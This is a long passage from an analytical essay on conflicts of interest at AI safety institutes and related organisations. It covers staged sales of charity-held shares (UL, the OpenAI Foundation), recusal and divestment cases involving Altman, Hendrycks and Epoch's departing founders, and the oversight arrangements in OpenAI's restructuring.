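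The most important instruction is when to sell. A director who can choose the date has a reason to watch the price and hope for good news before a sale. A schedule removes most of that discretion, but it has to suit a private company, whose shares have no open market and often cannot be transferred without the board's consent. The institute could tie its sales to events and, before signing the licence, negotiate the right to sell. For example, it might offer a third of its shares in any funding round that values the company above $100 million, another third a year later, and the rest in equal monthly amounts after the company lists on a stock market.

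At $12 a share, the first sale would bring in $4 million, more than the tool's original price. The institute would then hold 4 percent of the company, and a 10 percent change in the stake's value would equal 10 percent of the institute's budget. After the second sale, at the same share price, the same change would equal 5 percent of the budget, which is the trustees' limit.

Confidential test results are a harder problem. Suppose the testers find in March that the monitoring tool fails on a new type of model, and the institute is due to sell shares in April. The buyer would pay a price the institute knows is too high. In the United States, selling shares on the basis of confidential information can be illegal even when the company is private, particularly if a developer gave the institute access under a promise of secrecy. US securities rules offer a defence to sellers who follow a written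 plan they adopted before they had the information, which is another reason to fix the schedule early.

However, a plan does not make the April sale fair to the buyer. The institute should publish the result or make sure the buyer knows about it before the sale, and postpone the sale if it can do neither. It should never postpone the report, because users would be relying on a faulty tool so that the institute could get a better price. The person who decides when to publish should not know the sale dates. In an institute with 40 staff, the director may be unable to avoid knowing them, so she should let someone else decide when to publish reports on the tool.

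Proceeds from the stake should not reward the unit that did the work. Universities often do the opposite. Stanford, for example, shares licence revenue with the inventors' departments. This encourages departments to report inventions, but at a testing institute it would mean that the testers' budget rose with the value of a product they test. The institute could instead put the money in a general fund, spend a fixed percentage each year, and set the testing budget before anyone knows how much the shares sold for. The testers could still benefit indirectly if the fund paid the institute's rent and freed other money for testing. Giving the proceeds to an independent grantmaker would separate them from the testers more fully, but the institute would lose the income.

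These measures limit what people can do with the shares, but the institute still becomes richer if the company does well. Only selling or giving away the shares ends that interest.

### The OpenAI Foundation's holding

A charity's stake in a company can grow far larger than the rest of its assets, as the OpenAI Foundation's did. The foundation valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion in its tax filing for 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This included about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, with nearly all of its wealth in one company.

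The same filing shows grants of about $41 million in 2025, roughly $1 for every $4,000 of the holding. A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would have reduced the equity alone by about $14 billion, around 340 times the year's grants. OpenAI's share price therefore affects the Foundation's finances more than any plausible saving or fundraising could.

The comparison with grants is a little unfair, because OpenAI completed the restructuring that gave the Foundation its stake only in October 2025, and shares in a private company are not cash. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the Foundation announced nearly all of the year's grants in early December. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 lists only $7.6 million in grants under its charitable programmes.

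Giving has since grown quickly. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). The $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the holding's value at the end of 2025.

US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be over $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. It also limits how much of a business they and their insiders can own. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that these rules do not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity. Its board can therefore keep the whole stake for as long as it likes.

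The concentration matters because the Foundation's priorities include reducing the harms of AI development. Research on those harms could lead to rules or publicity that hurt OpenAI's sales, so a board that approved it would risk the source of its future grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities and foundations have raised concerns about the Foundation's independence. There is no public evidence that the Foundation has turned down a grant for this reason, but outsiders would rarely learn of such a refusal.

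The Foundation has reasons to keep its shares. If OpenAI's value keeps rising, each share sold today means less money for grants later. The Foundation's leaders may also think that a large stake gives the company and the charity a common purpose. But a charity that exists partly to guard against one company's mistakes will most need its own money when that company is in trouble, and the company's shares will be worth least then.

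The Foundation may soon find it easier to sell shares. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but has not settled on a date, and calls it unusual for a charity to steer a company through a public offering. The Foundation's control comes from special shares, so it could sell ordinary equity without necessarily losing control. A published schedule of sales would be especially useful because the Foundation's directors will often know more about OpenAI than the buyers do.

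### How UL sold part of its company

UL has taken a testing company public while keeping it under nonprofit control. UL dates back to 1894, and its mark appears on billions of products. UL Research Institutes, a charity that studies threats to safety, is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that writes safety standards. UL Standards & Engagement controls the public company, UL Solutions, which tests and certifies manufacturers' products for a fee and had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025.

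The parent charity's accounts, in Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance*, describe three public sales of UL Solutions shares. The standards nonprofit sold the shares each time, so it received the money and the company did not.

| Date | Shares sold | Price per share | Raised before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (flotation) | 38.9 million | $28 | $1.09 billion |
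| September 2024 | 23.0 million | $49 | $1.13 billion |
| December 2025 | 14.4 million | $78 | $1.12 billion |

By selling in stages, the nonprofit raised $3.3 billion, compared with the roughly $2.1 billion it would have raised by selling all of these shares at the flotation price. The shares could instead have lost value, as they did for investors in Paige.AI. A staged sale keeps an owner from selling everything on one bad day, but it cannot protect against a long decline.

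At the end of 2025, UL's two nonprofits held $6.55 billion in shares, bonds and private funds outside UL Solutions. Under their liquidity rules, they must be able to withdraw at least 40 to 50 percent within a year and 80 percent within three years. They could therefore keep paying for safety research for a long time if UL Solutions failed. The OpenAI Foundation had no comparable reserve at the end of 2025.

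Even so, UL has reduced its dependence on the company without ending it. At the December 2025 price, the remaining shares were worth about $9.7 billion, more than the whole portfolio. The standards nonprofit still gains if its standards bring UL Solutions more testing work, and it may lose if they drive customers away. UL Solutions warns investors in its annual report that the charity's research could have negative implications for customers and that new standards could force them to redesign products. Investors who have read this have little ground to complain if the nonprofits later publish something inconvenient, though the warning does not show how often the nonprofits do so.

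UL's standards nonprofit also still decides when to sell its shares and how many, and may consider its own funding needs. In its latest sale, a fixed formula set the price but not the date. secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026) summarises a November 2026 filing in which UL Solutions agreed to buy back $130 million of shares from the nonprofit at the average price over the previous five trading days, less 2 percent.

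A formula like this is useful when an owner sells to a company it controls, because neither side can easily favour the other on price, but the choice of date still matters. The company announced the purchase together with a $350 million acquisition, and the five-day average ended the day before, so the price could not reflect investors' reaction to the acquisition. Both parties to the sale may have known about the acquisition before the public did. Fixing the sale date months earlier would have left less doubt about whether the timing favoured one side.

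The nonprofit's extra votes guarantee it control until April 2031 at the latest. That control ends sooner if the nonprofit holds less than 35 percent of the ten-vote shares it had just after the flotation. At the end of 2025 it still had about 77 percent of them. The more shares UL sells to diversify, the closer it comes to losing control, so its trustees cannot separate the financial decision from the safety decision. An AI safety institute that wants to sell its shares and keep a veto should write the veto into the company's charter as a separate right before the first investors buy in.

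## Rules for people with roles or money on both sides

After an institution sells its shares in a company, its own people may still own some. At the hypothetical institute, a trustee wants to invest in the monitoring company and two researchers plan to found it. If the institute takes a seat on the company's board, it will also have to appoint someone to fill it. Each of these people could influence decisions at the institute that affect their own money or their other job.

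### Four remedies

Disclosure means telling colleagues or readers about an interest and continuing to work. Recusal means staying out of particular decisions. Divestment ends the interest, usually through a sale or a gift. A ban stops people in a given role from acquiring the interest or holding the outside post.

Everyone should disclose their roles and financial interests in both the institution and the company, because the institution cannot manage an interest it does not know about. How much more it should ask of someone depends on their role.

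| Role | What disclosure achieves | Where recusal works | Where divestment works | Where a ban works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Other trustees know whose advice to discount | A single deal, while most trustees have no stake | Shares she bought before the company dealt with the institution | New investments in the institution's own spinouts |
| Representative on the company's board | Both boards know whom she represents | The institution's decisions about the company | Shares or options the company has already given her | Personal pay from the company |
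| Chief executive | Trustees can see what she might gain | Rare deals that trustees can handle without her staff | Holdings in companies that deal with the institution regularly | Board seats at companies in the same field |
| Researcher | Readers can allow for the interest | A single test or paper | Small holdings, since founders will seldom agree to sell | Leading tests of the company's product |
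| Departing founder | Managers can reassign sensitive work | The weeks between giving notice and leaving | Seldom, since the shares are part of the reason to leave | Taking confidential data or unpublished tests |

### Trustees

Recusal is usually enough when one trustee has a stake in one deal, as long as she also stays out of later decisions about the company, such as whether to renew its licence. It becomes less adequate as more trustees invest. If three of the institute's seven trustees buy shares, the other four have to negotiate a price that affects almost half the board. They will work with those colleagues for years and may want their support on other matters. If four buy shares, a minority of the board decides for the institute. The trustees could agree in advance that once more than two of them have a stake, a panel of mostly outsiders will recommend the terms.

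Memorial Sloan Kettering said it had used recusal for Paige.AI, but its staff still objected. According to ProPublica, the hospital announced a moratorium in September 2018 on board members investing in start-ups that originated there or joining those companies' boards. The moratorium on investing covered only new deals, so it did not affect existing investments in Paige.AI.

In January 2019 the hospital permanently barred board members from investing in companies it had helped found. According to ProPublica, it also made permanent a rule against employees accepting personal pay for representing it on company boards, and barred its top executives from serving on the boards of drug and healthcare companies.

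A trustee loses little from a ban on investing, because she can put her money into thousands of other companies. The ban may hurt the spinout more if outside investors are scarce, as the hospital's honorary chairman said they were for Paige.AI. An institute in that position could let a trustee invest, but only after an outsider has negotiated the price and bought most of the shares on offer. It should apply the same rule to her close relatives and to any fund she controls. The five-year insider rule in US tax law would still cover her if she resigned to invest.

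### The institution's representative on the company's board

A vice president's windfall prompted the hospital's rule on pay. In August 2015 Gregory Raskin, who ran the hospital's technology development office, approved a licence to Y-mAbs Therapeutics, a start-up developing the hospital's experimental treatments for childhood cancer. Within weeks he joined the company's board as the hospital's representative. He then had to recuse himself from the hospital's decisions about Y-mAbs and could not sign agreements with the company.

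Y-mAbs gave Raskin the same package as its other outside directors, including stock options. When the company went public in September 2018, the options he could already exercise were worth about $675,000 and those that would vest later about $616,000. Shares he had bought at a discount were worth about $106,000 more than he had paid. The total came to nearly $1.4 million. The hospital's 8.45 percent stake was worth $73 million.

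A hospital spokeswoman told ProPublica that Raskin had fully disclosed his ties and that he raised the matter with the hospital's leaders on the day trading began. After reporters asked about his pay, the hospital said that such money would go to the institution in future. Raskin said he was committing all of his to the hospital.

He had therefore followed the disclosure and recusal rules. But his recusal began only after he had signed the licence, so it did not cover the decision that set the hospital's terms. It also did not apply to his work on the company's board, where he was supposed to look after the hospital's interests while holding options that would gain value if the share price rose. An institution that plans to put someone on a company's board should choose that person before negotiations start and keep them out of the licence talks.

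Handing over the pay removes the personal gain, but the director's loyalty is still divided because they also owe duties to the company. Research institutions disagree about whether their employees should represent them on company boards. The Cleveland Clinic allowed it if the employees did not profit personally, and MD Anderson's representative served unpaid. The University of Utah did not allow it. Karin Immergluck, who ran Stanford's licensing office, said she would not take a board seat in this role because outsiders "might ask who you are representing".

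Memorial Sloan Kettering has since tightened its rule. Its *Conflict of Interest and Commitment* (2026) bars anyone with the title of senior vice president or above from representing the hospital on a spinout's board. This keeps the people with the most power over budgets and promotions away from the company, though a more junior representative may find it harder to stand up to experienced investors.

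Confidentiality is a further problem for an AI safety institute with a seat on the company's board. Suppose its representative learns at a board meeting that the company's monitoring tool misses a common type of attack. Her duty to the company may prevent her from telling the institute's testers, who are about to recommend such tools to the public. Before she takes the seat, the institute should negotiate a written right for her to pass on serious safety faults. If the institute owns only a small, passive stake, it may do better to leave the seat empty and ask for regular reports under the licence.

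### Chief executives

Recusal works less well for a chief executive than for a trustee, because the people who decide in her absence usually report to her. It is also impractical if she has ties to a company her institution constantly deals with. Craig Thompson, Memorial Sloan Kettering's chief executive, sat on the board of the drugmaker Merck, which paid him about $300,000 in 2017. Merck makes Keytruda, a major cancer drug, so the head of a cancer hospital could hardly avoid every decision that affected the company.

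Thompson, the hospital's chief executive, left the Merck board in October 2018, a few months before the hospital announced its ban. The crisis had begun with reports that José Baselga, the chief medical officer, had failed to disclose in dozens of journal articles that companies had paid him millions of dollars. He resigned within days of the first report. Enforcing disclosure alone would not have changed how much Merck paid Thompson.

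The hospital's ban on senior executives joining health companies' boards is now a rebuttable presumption, which means it applies unless someone makes a case for an exception. Under the 2026 policy, a joint committee of the hospital's boards can allow an executive to join for a "compelling reason", if the seat would significantly advance the hospital's mission. This process is useful only if the committee sometimes refuses, which outsiders could check if the hospital published the number of requests and approvals.

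An equivalent rule would bar the director of an institute that tests AI models from holding board seats or shares in AI developers or in companies that sell them safety tools. She could still advise a developer without pay if the trustees agreed, but the institute would then need someone else to oversee tests of that developer's models.

### What OpenAI's leaders own

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company revealed unusually detailed figures about chief executive Sam Altman's investments. A document shown in court in May 2026 listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) values these holdings at more than $2 billion in total. The table gives the holdings for which Reuters reported a value.

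| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy, a fusion company | $1.7 billion | Agreements on buying power in future |
| Stripe, a financial software company | $633 million | An unspecified deal |
| Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing drug company | $258 million | An unspecified deal |
| Cerebras, a chipmaker | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
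| Reddit | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million at its 2024 flotation | A 2024 content deal |

The size of each stake matters as much as the number of companies. The Cerebras deal is large, but Altman's stake in Cerebras is less than a thousandth of his net worth, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. His Helion stake accounts for about two fifths of that estimate. Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, which avoids one conflict but leaves his outside investments as the main source of his wealth.

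Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also testified about his holdings. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports that he had shares in Helion and Cerebras, and that he held the Cerebras shares when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. In 2017, Altman had also given him a stake in the Altman family office that was then worth $10 million.

Altman denied Musk's claims and testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. OpenAI said that Musk wanted to control the company and was bitter about its success. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not set a standard for how a chief executive should handle his investments.

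### When recusal stops working

Recusal is meant to produce the decision the institution would have made if the recused person had no stake in it. It is unlikely to do so if the people still deciding know what that person wants or have similar interests themselves.

When someone is recused from a decision, colleagues may still know what that person wants, as Altman's dealings with Helion show. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. The board therefore already knew his opinion when the companies signed an agreement in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides". When Musk's lawyer asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire.

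The largest proposal came later. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, although he had formally recused himself from decisions about the company. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman owned roughly a third of Helion, so the paper value of his stake could have risen from about $1.7 billion to around $10 billion.

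Some employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026), which is investigating OpenAI's conflict policies, quotes the *Journal* as reporting that the proposal "unnerved" some staff. Those staff stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they worried their messages might end up in court. When staff keep quiet for that reason, decision-makers don't hear criticism they need.

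OpenAI turned the investment down, which is evidence that the company could refuse its chief executive. But it signed a separate agreement for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion then cited that contract to potential investors. OpenAI may well need the power, but Helion has not yet shown that fusion can produce it commercially, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have chosen Helion if its chief executive had owned no Helion shares.

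Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, which ended his duties to the company but left him with a financial interest in its success. In a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, he said he would stay out of the negotiations because of that interest.

Recusal from one company's contracts can also be too narrow. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did so while chairing Helion's board. Rejecting another power supplier could help Helion even if nobody mentioned Helion in the meeting.

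The Reddit deal raised the opposite difficulty, because the person with the conflict knew the most. Altman took part in the talks while he held a large stake in Reddit. He said the board had asked him to because he had the most context, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve any final terms. Musk's lawyer called this an "obvious conflict", and Altman called it a "standard corporate recusal". Altman was recused from approving the terms, but anyone who helps negotiate a price influences it. The board could instead have asked him to brief another negotiator and then leave the talks.

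A substitute decision-maker may also have a conflict of interest. If Altman stepped out of a decision about Helion and Brockman took over, someone with Helion shares would still be making the decision. Brockman also has a stake in Altman's family office. Musk's aide Jared Birchall wrote in 2017 that this stake would give Brockman "greater allegiance to Sam". Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

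The board may have similar problems. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page by critics of the company, alleges that the director Adam D'Angelo also owned Cerebras shares, and points out that the board's chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The nonprofit's board has nearly the same members, so referring a deal to it would add few new people to review it.

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy. It also set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers. It has not published the details of these safeguards, but they may be strict, and the refusal to invest in Helion suggests they have some effect. Publishing the policy would at least show whether recusal begins when an executive first suggests a deal or only when the board votes.

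Stock market rules might eventually force more disclosure. US-listed companies must report deals above $120,000 in which an executive, a director or a close relative of either has a material interest. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

The hypothetical institute can avoid many of these arguments by defining recusal in writing. An executive with a stake would mention a possible deal once, to one trustee, and would not recommend it to staff. She would take no part in choosing the supplier, judging its rivals, or negotiating, approving or enforcing the contract. Staff who review the deal would report to that trustee, who would also decide their next pay rise. If the institute cannot find a capable person outside her influence, or if such deals come up several times a year, she should sell her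 shares or the institute should buy from someone else.

### Gray Swan and what divestment leaves in place

Dan Hendrycks chose to divest from Gray Swan AI, a company he co-founded that sells AI security products. He also founded and directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of advanced AI. Hendrycks played a big part in drafting the bill.

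Critics argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill he had helped write, because it would require AI companies to use auditing tools (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*).

Gray Swan (2024) denied this on 25 July 2024. The company said that it held no position on SB 1047, would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and was not and would not become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to "avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

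The denial addresses the charge that Gray Swan planned to sell the audits, but the company could still have benefited from the bill, since a law that makes developers prove their models are safe could increase demand for many kinds of security products. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can measure any gain to Gray Swan. Hendrycks was already a prominent advocate on AI risk, so his support for the bill does not need a financial explanation.

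Divestment ended his direct financial interest while the bill was still before the legislature, but it could not undo decisions he had made about the bill while he owned the shares. Gray Swan did not announce who received the shares or at what price. A cash sale to a stranger separates an owner from a company more fully than a transfer to a friend who might later return the shares. He could have removed doubt about such a return by publicly promising not to accept equity in the company for several years.

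Hendrycks also kept his advisory role, which gave him a reason to want the company to do well. An adviser may feel loyal to people he helped start a business, and his reputation may depend on theirs. Hendrycks has held other advisory posts on similar terms. He said in November 2024 that xAI, Musk's AI company, paid him $1 a year and that Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, would pay him $12 and give him no equity. These sums show that he was not advising for the money, but he still had a working relationship with companies whose products a safety organisation might have to criticise.

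If an institution's leader divests but continues to advise the company, the institution should keep her out of decisions about the company's products. If she also lobbies, the institution should disclose her advisory role in every submission on rules that could affect the company's market. She could end the remaining conflict by resigning as an adviser, but the company would lose her advice on safety, which may be worth more to the public than complete separation.

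### Researchers who found companies

Researchers can own far more of a spinout than administrators do. Nai-Kong Cheung, the hospital oncologist whose laboratory developed the Y-mAbs treatments, had a stake worth $64.5 million, about 46 times Raskin's windfall. The hospital's 2018 rule on pay did not cover researchers whose discoveries led to new drugs. An inventor's shares reward the invention and may encourage her to spend years developing it, which is a good reason to treat researchers differently. But a researcher's judgement about whether a treatment works matters more to patients than an administrator's.

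Memorial Sloan Kettering's 2026 policy restricts who can lead a study that tests an intervention on people. Researchers normally cannot be the principal or co-principal investigator if they own any shares in a private company connected to the trial, own more than $25,000 of shares in such a company that is publicly listed, or invented the patented work being tested. A committee can make an exception in compelling circumstances. It considers whether the researcher has unique expertise, how risky the trial is for participants, and whether the design limits bias, for example through blinding.

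A rule based on titles can fail to cover the person with the most influence. James Wilson was not the principal investigator of the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, but he helped design it and analyse its results. The hospital's policy allows a management plan to set stricter conditions, such as a bar on collecting or analysing data, and requires the plan to be in force before the work starts.

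The hypothetical institute could adopt a similar presumption that nobody with shares in the monitoring company may design, run or write up a test of its product. The tool's inventor could explain to the testers how it works, since she knows it best, but she should not choose the attacks they try. The researcher who runs the institute's model tests has a wider conflict, because he also tests models from the company's likely customers. He would have to stay out of so many tests that the institute should appoint a new head of testing as soon as he commits to founding the company.

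Staff have to disclose conflicts early enough for an AI safety institute to act on them. Memorial Sloan Kettering requires employees to report any stake in a private company within 30 days, even if it is worth nothing. That limit is sensible for a hospital, but an AI test may be over in two weeks, so the institute should ask its researchers to report an offer of shares before they accept it.

An institute also has to decide how long a founder may keep both jobs. The hospital generally lets its faculty spend about 25 working days a year on outside work. It allows some of them to run early-stage companies they founded, and may limit how long they do so. An institute with 40 staff could require founders to choose one employer after six months. A short overlap helps with handing over the technology, but if it goes on too long, colleagues are left unsure which employer a request comes from.

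### Staff who leave to start a company

Three researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests such as FrontierMath, left in 2025 to found the company Mechanize. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that the company's aim was "the full automation of the economy". Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched in April, but Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022, planned to stay "for another month or so". Epoch has no known stake in Mechanize.

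The announcement drew angry replies. Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Another user of X took the news as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had contributed directly to work on more powerful AI. Some forum commenters assumed that Mechanize would use tests built at Epoch, and one wondered whether it would have to pay for them. The people who voiced these suspicions offered no documents to support them.

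The suspicion about tests had some basis, because Mechanize planned to make benchmarks, simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems, and Epoch also builds benchmarks. But Epoch publishes much of its research, and former employees can use published work as freely as anyone else. A real dispute would be about unpublished test questions, private data or software that the founders had written as employees. There is no public evidence that they took any of these.

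An institution can make such a dispute less likely with a clear rule that staff must give notice when they register a company, ask an investor for money or invite a colleague to join, whichever comes first. From that day, the employee would lose access to unpublished tests that the company could use, and someone else would review any of her reports that might affect its market. This is fairer than requiring staff to report every idea, which would be intrusive and impossible to enforce because they may think about starting a company for years.

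Two of the founders planned to stay at Epoch for a month after the announcement. That could have helped them hand over projects, but it also meant they would be working for a research nonprofit while publicly committed to a business in the same field. Epoch did not immediately comment to Dyos, and how it divided their work that month is not public. The months before the announcement matter more, because outsiders did not yet know about the company. An institution should therefore ask departing founders to list any work they have already done for the new company, when they did it and whose equipment they used.

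Harsh rules could backfire, because staff who expect to be dismissed as soon as they mention a company will keep quiet until the last moment. The institution could promise to pay staff through a notice period of, say, two months if they report on time. It should also not rely on noncompete agreements, because California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most of them.

Funders' expectations are harder to settle afterwards. Some forum commenters felt that donations for AI safety had paid to train people who now wanted to speed AI up. One pointed out that in early 2023 Epoch had sought funds to last until September 2025, so donors might have paid for work by people whose views later changed. Others replied that Epoch had never claimed to campaign for safety, and that Barnett had been open about his doubts. Jaime Sevilla, another of Epoch's founders, wrote that its staff held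 a range of views and that he had become more sceptical about the risks.

Epoch's stated purpose, as Dyos quotes it, was to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast its effects on the economy and society. Researchers can do that whether they hope for faster progress or fear it. A donor who received the promised research therefore has a weak claim to a refund if the researchers later founded a company. The claim would be stronger if the institution had promised to slow AI development, or if its leaders had planned the company while still raising money and hadn't disclosed it.

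Donors and institutions can settle most of this in the grant agreement. The agreement could name the staff the project depends on and require the institution to tell the donor within two weeks if one of them gives notice. The donor could then ask for any unspent money back. The agreement could also require the institution to publish the results openly, so that a departing founder's company gets no exclusive use of work the donor paid for.

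## Who controls safety decisions once the company has investors

Recusal and divestment keep people with a stake out of a decision, but they don't settle who makes it. Suppose the hypothetical institute's monitoring company is about to release a new version of its tool when an engineer finds that it misses a common type of attack. Fixing it would take three months and lose the company its largest customer. The investors will probably want to release the tool on time. Any power to stop them has to be written into the company's charter or a contract before they invest, because they have little reason to grant it afterwards.

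OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company. Apollo Research became a free-standing company and reserved board seats for people who may put its mission first.

### OpenAI's route to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial arm to raise money. The nonprofit managed this business. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

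In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes a plan in which a new PBC would have run the business, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal and advocacy groups, opposed the plan.

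The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After both offices pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. When the restructuring was completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to profits above the cap and received 26 percent of the new company.

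### What OpenAI agreed with California

The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object in return for commitments that the two sides set out in a memorandum. Delaware secured nearly the same commitments.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its charter, sell material assets or create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors. This control has no fixed end date, whereas UL's control of its testing company ends by 2031. However, the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares whenever it chooses.

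Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation requires a two-thirds shareholder vote and prevents the other shareholders from removing more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's ordinary shares help protect directors from such a vote. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal with its 26 percent, the others need about 90 percent of their own votes to succeed. If the Foundation sold shares until it held only 10 percent of the company, they would need about 74 percent. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a director who expects to be removed for delaying a product may hesitate to delay it.

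On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, whereas the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. If a delay would make a model safer but cost $1 billion in sales, an ordinary public benefit corporation's directors could count the lost sales against the delay, while OpenAI's directors should ignore them.

Money can still influence such a decision indirectly, because a director may sincerely believe that OpenAI needs the sales to stay ahead of less careful rivals and that staying ahead serves the mission. The memorandum also does not define "safety and security issues" in any detail. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

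The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety. OpenAI had to send this contract to the attorney general, but it has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has to approve a risky training run or only the release that follows.

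The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they are given. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one more nonprofit director served only on the nonprofit's board.

The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, but only if the nonprofit asks for them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. That is an unusually strong right for a charity to have over a company.

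The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but three weeks is a short time to assess a deal of this size. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a deal. A sale of material assets that left control unchanged would need the Foundation's approval but would not require notice to the state.

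### Two directors out of eleven

On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The other is Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation's remaining nine directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second nonprofit-only director, and during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices.

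The overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to remove the company's directors, because those directors make up most of the Foundation's board. To remove one, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the nine shared directors. The shared directors also hold a majority on any safety committee with five or more members, because at most two members can come from outside the company's board. The memorandum protects the committee's authority and requires its chair to stay off the company's board, but it does not protect the chair from being replaced.

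Shared directors have some advantages. They know the business, and executives would find it harder to mislead them than a separate board that met four times a year. The mission-only rule also gives them the same duty on safety in both roles. Their duties are more likely to conflict over money, for example when the Foundation considers selling shares at a time that would embarrass the company.

OpenAI must train the shared directors every year on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the nonprofit first.

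A fully separate board may also lack the practical power to enforce a decision that the company's staff and funders refuse to accept. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had undisputed legal control and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and some investors considered suing. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

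In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion, and he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

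### The safety committee's first year

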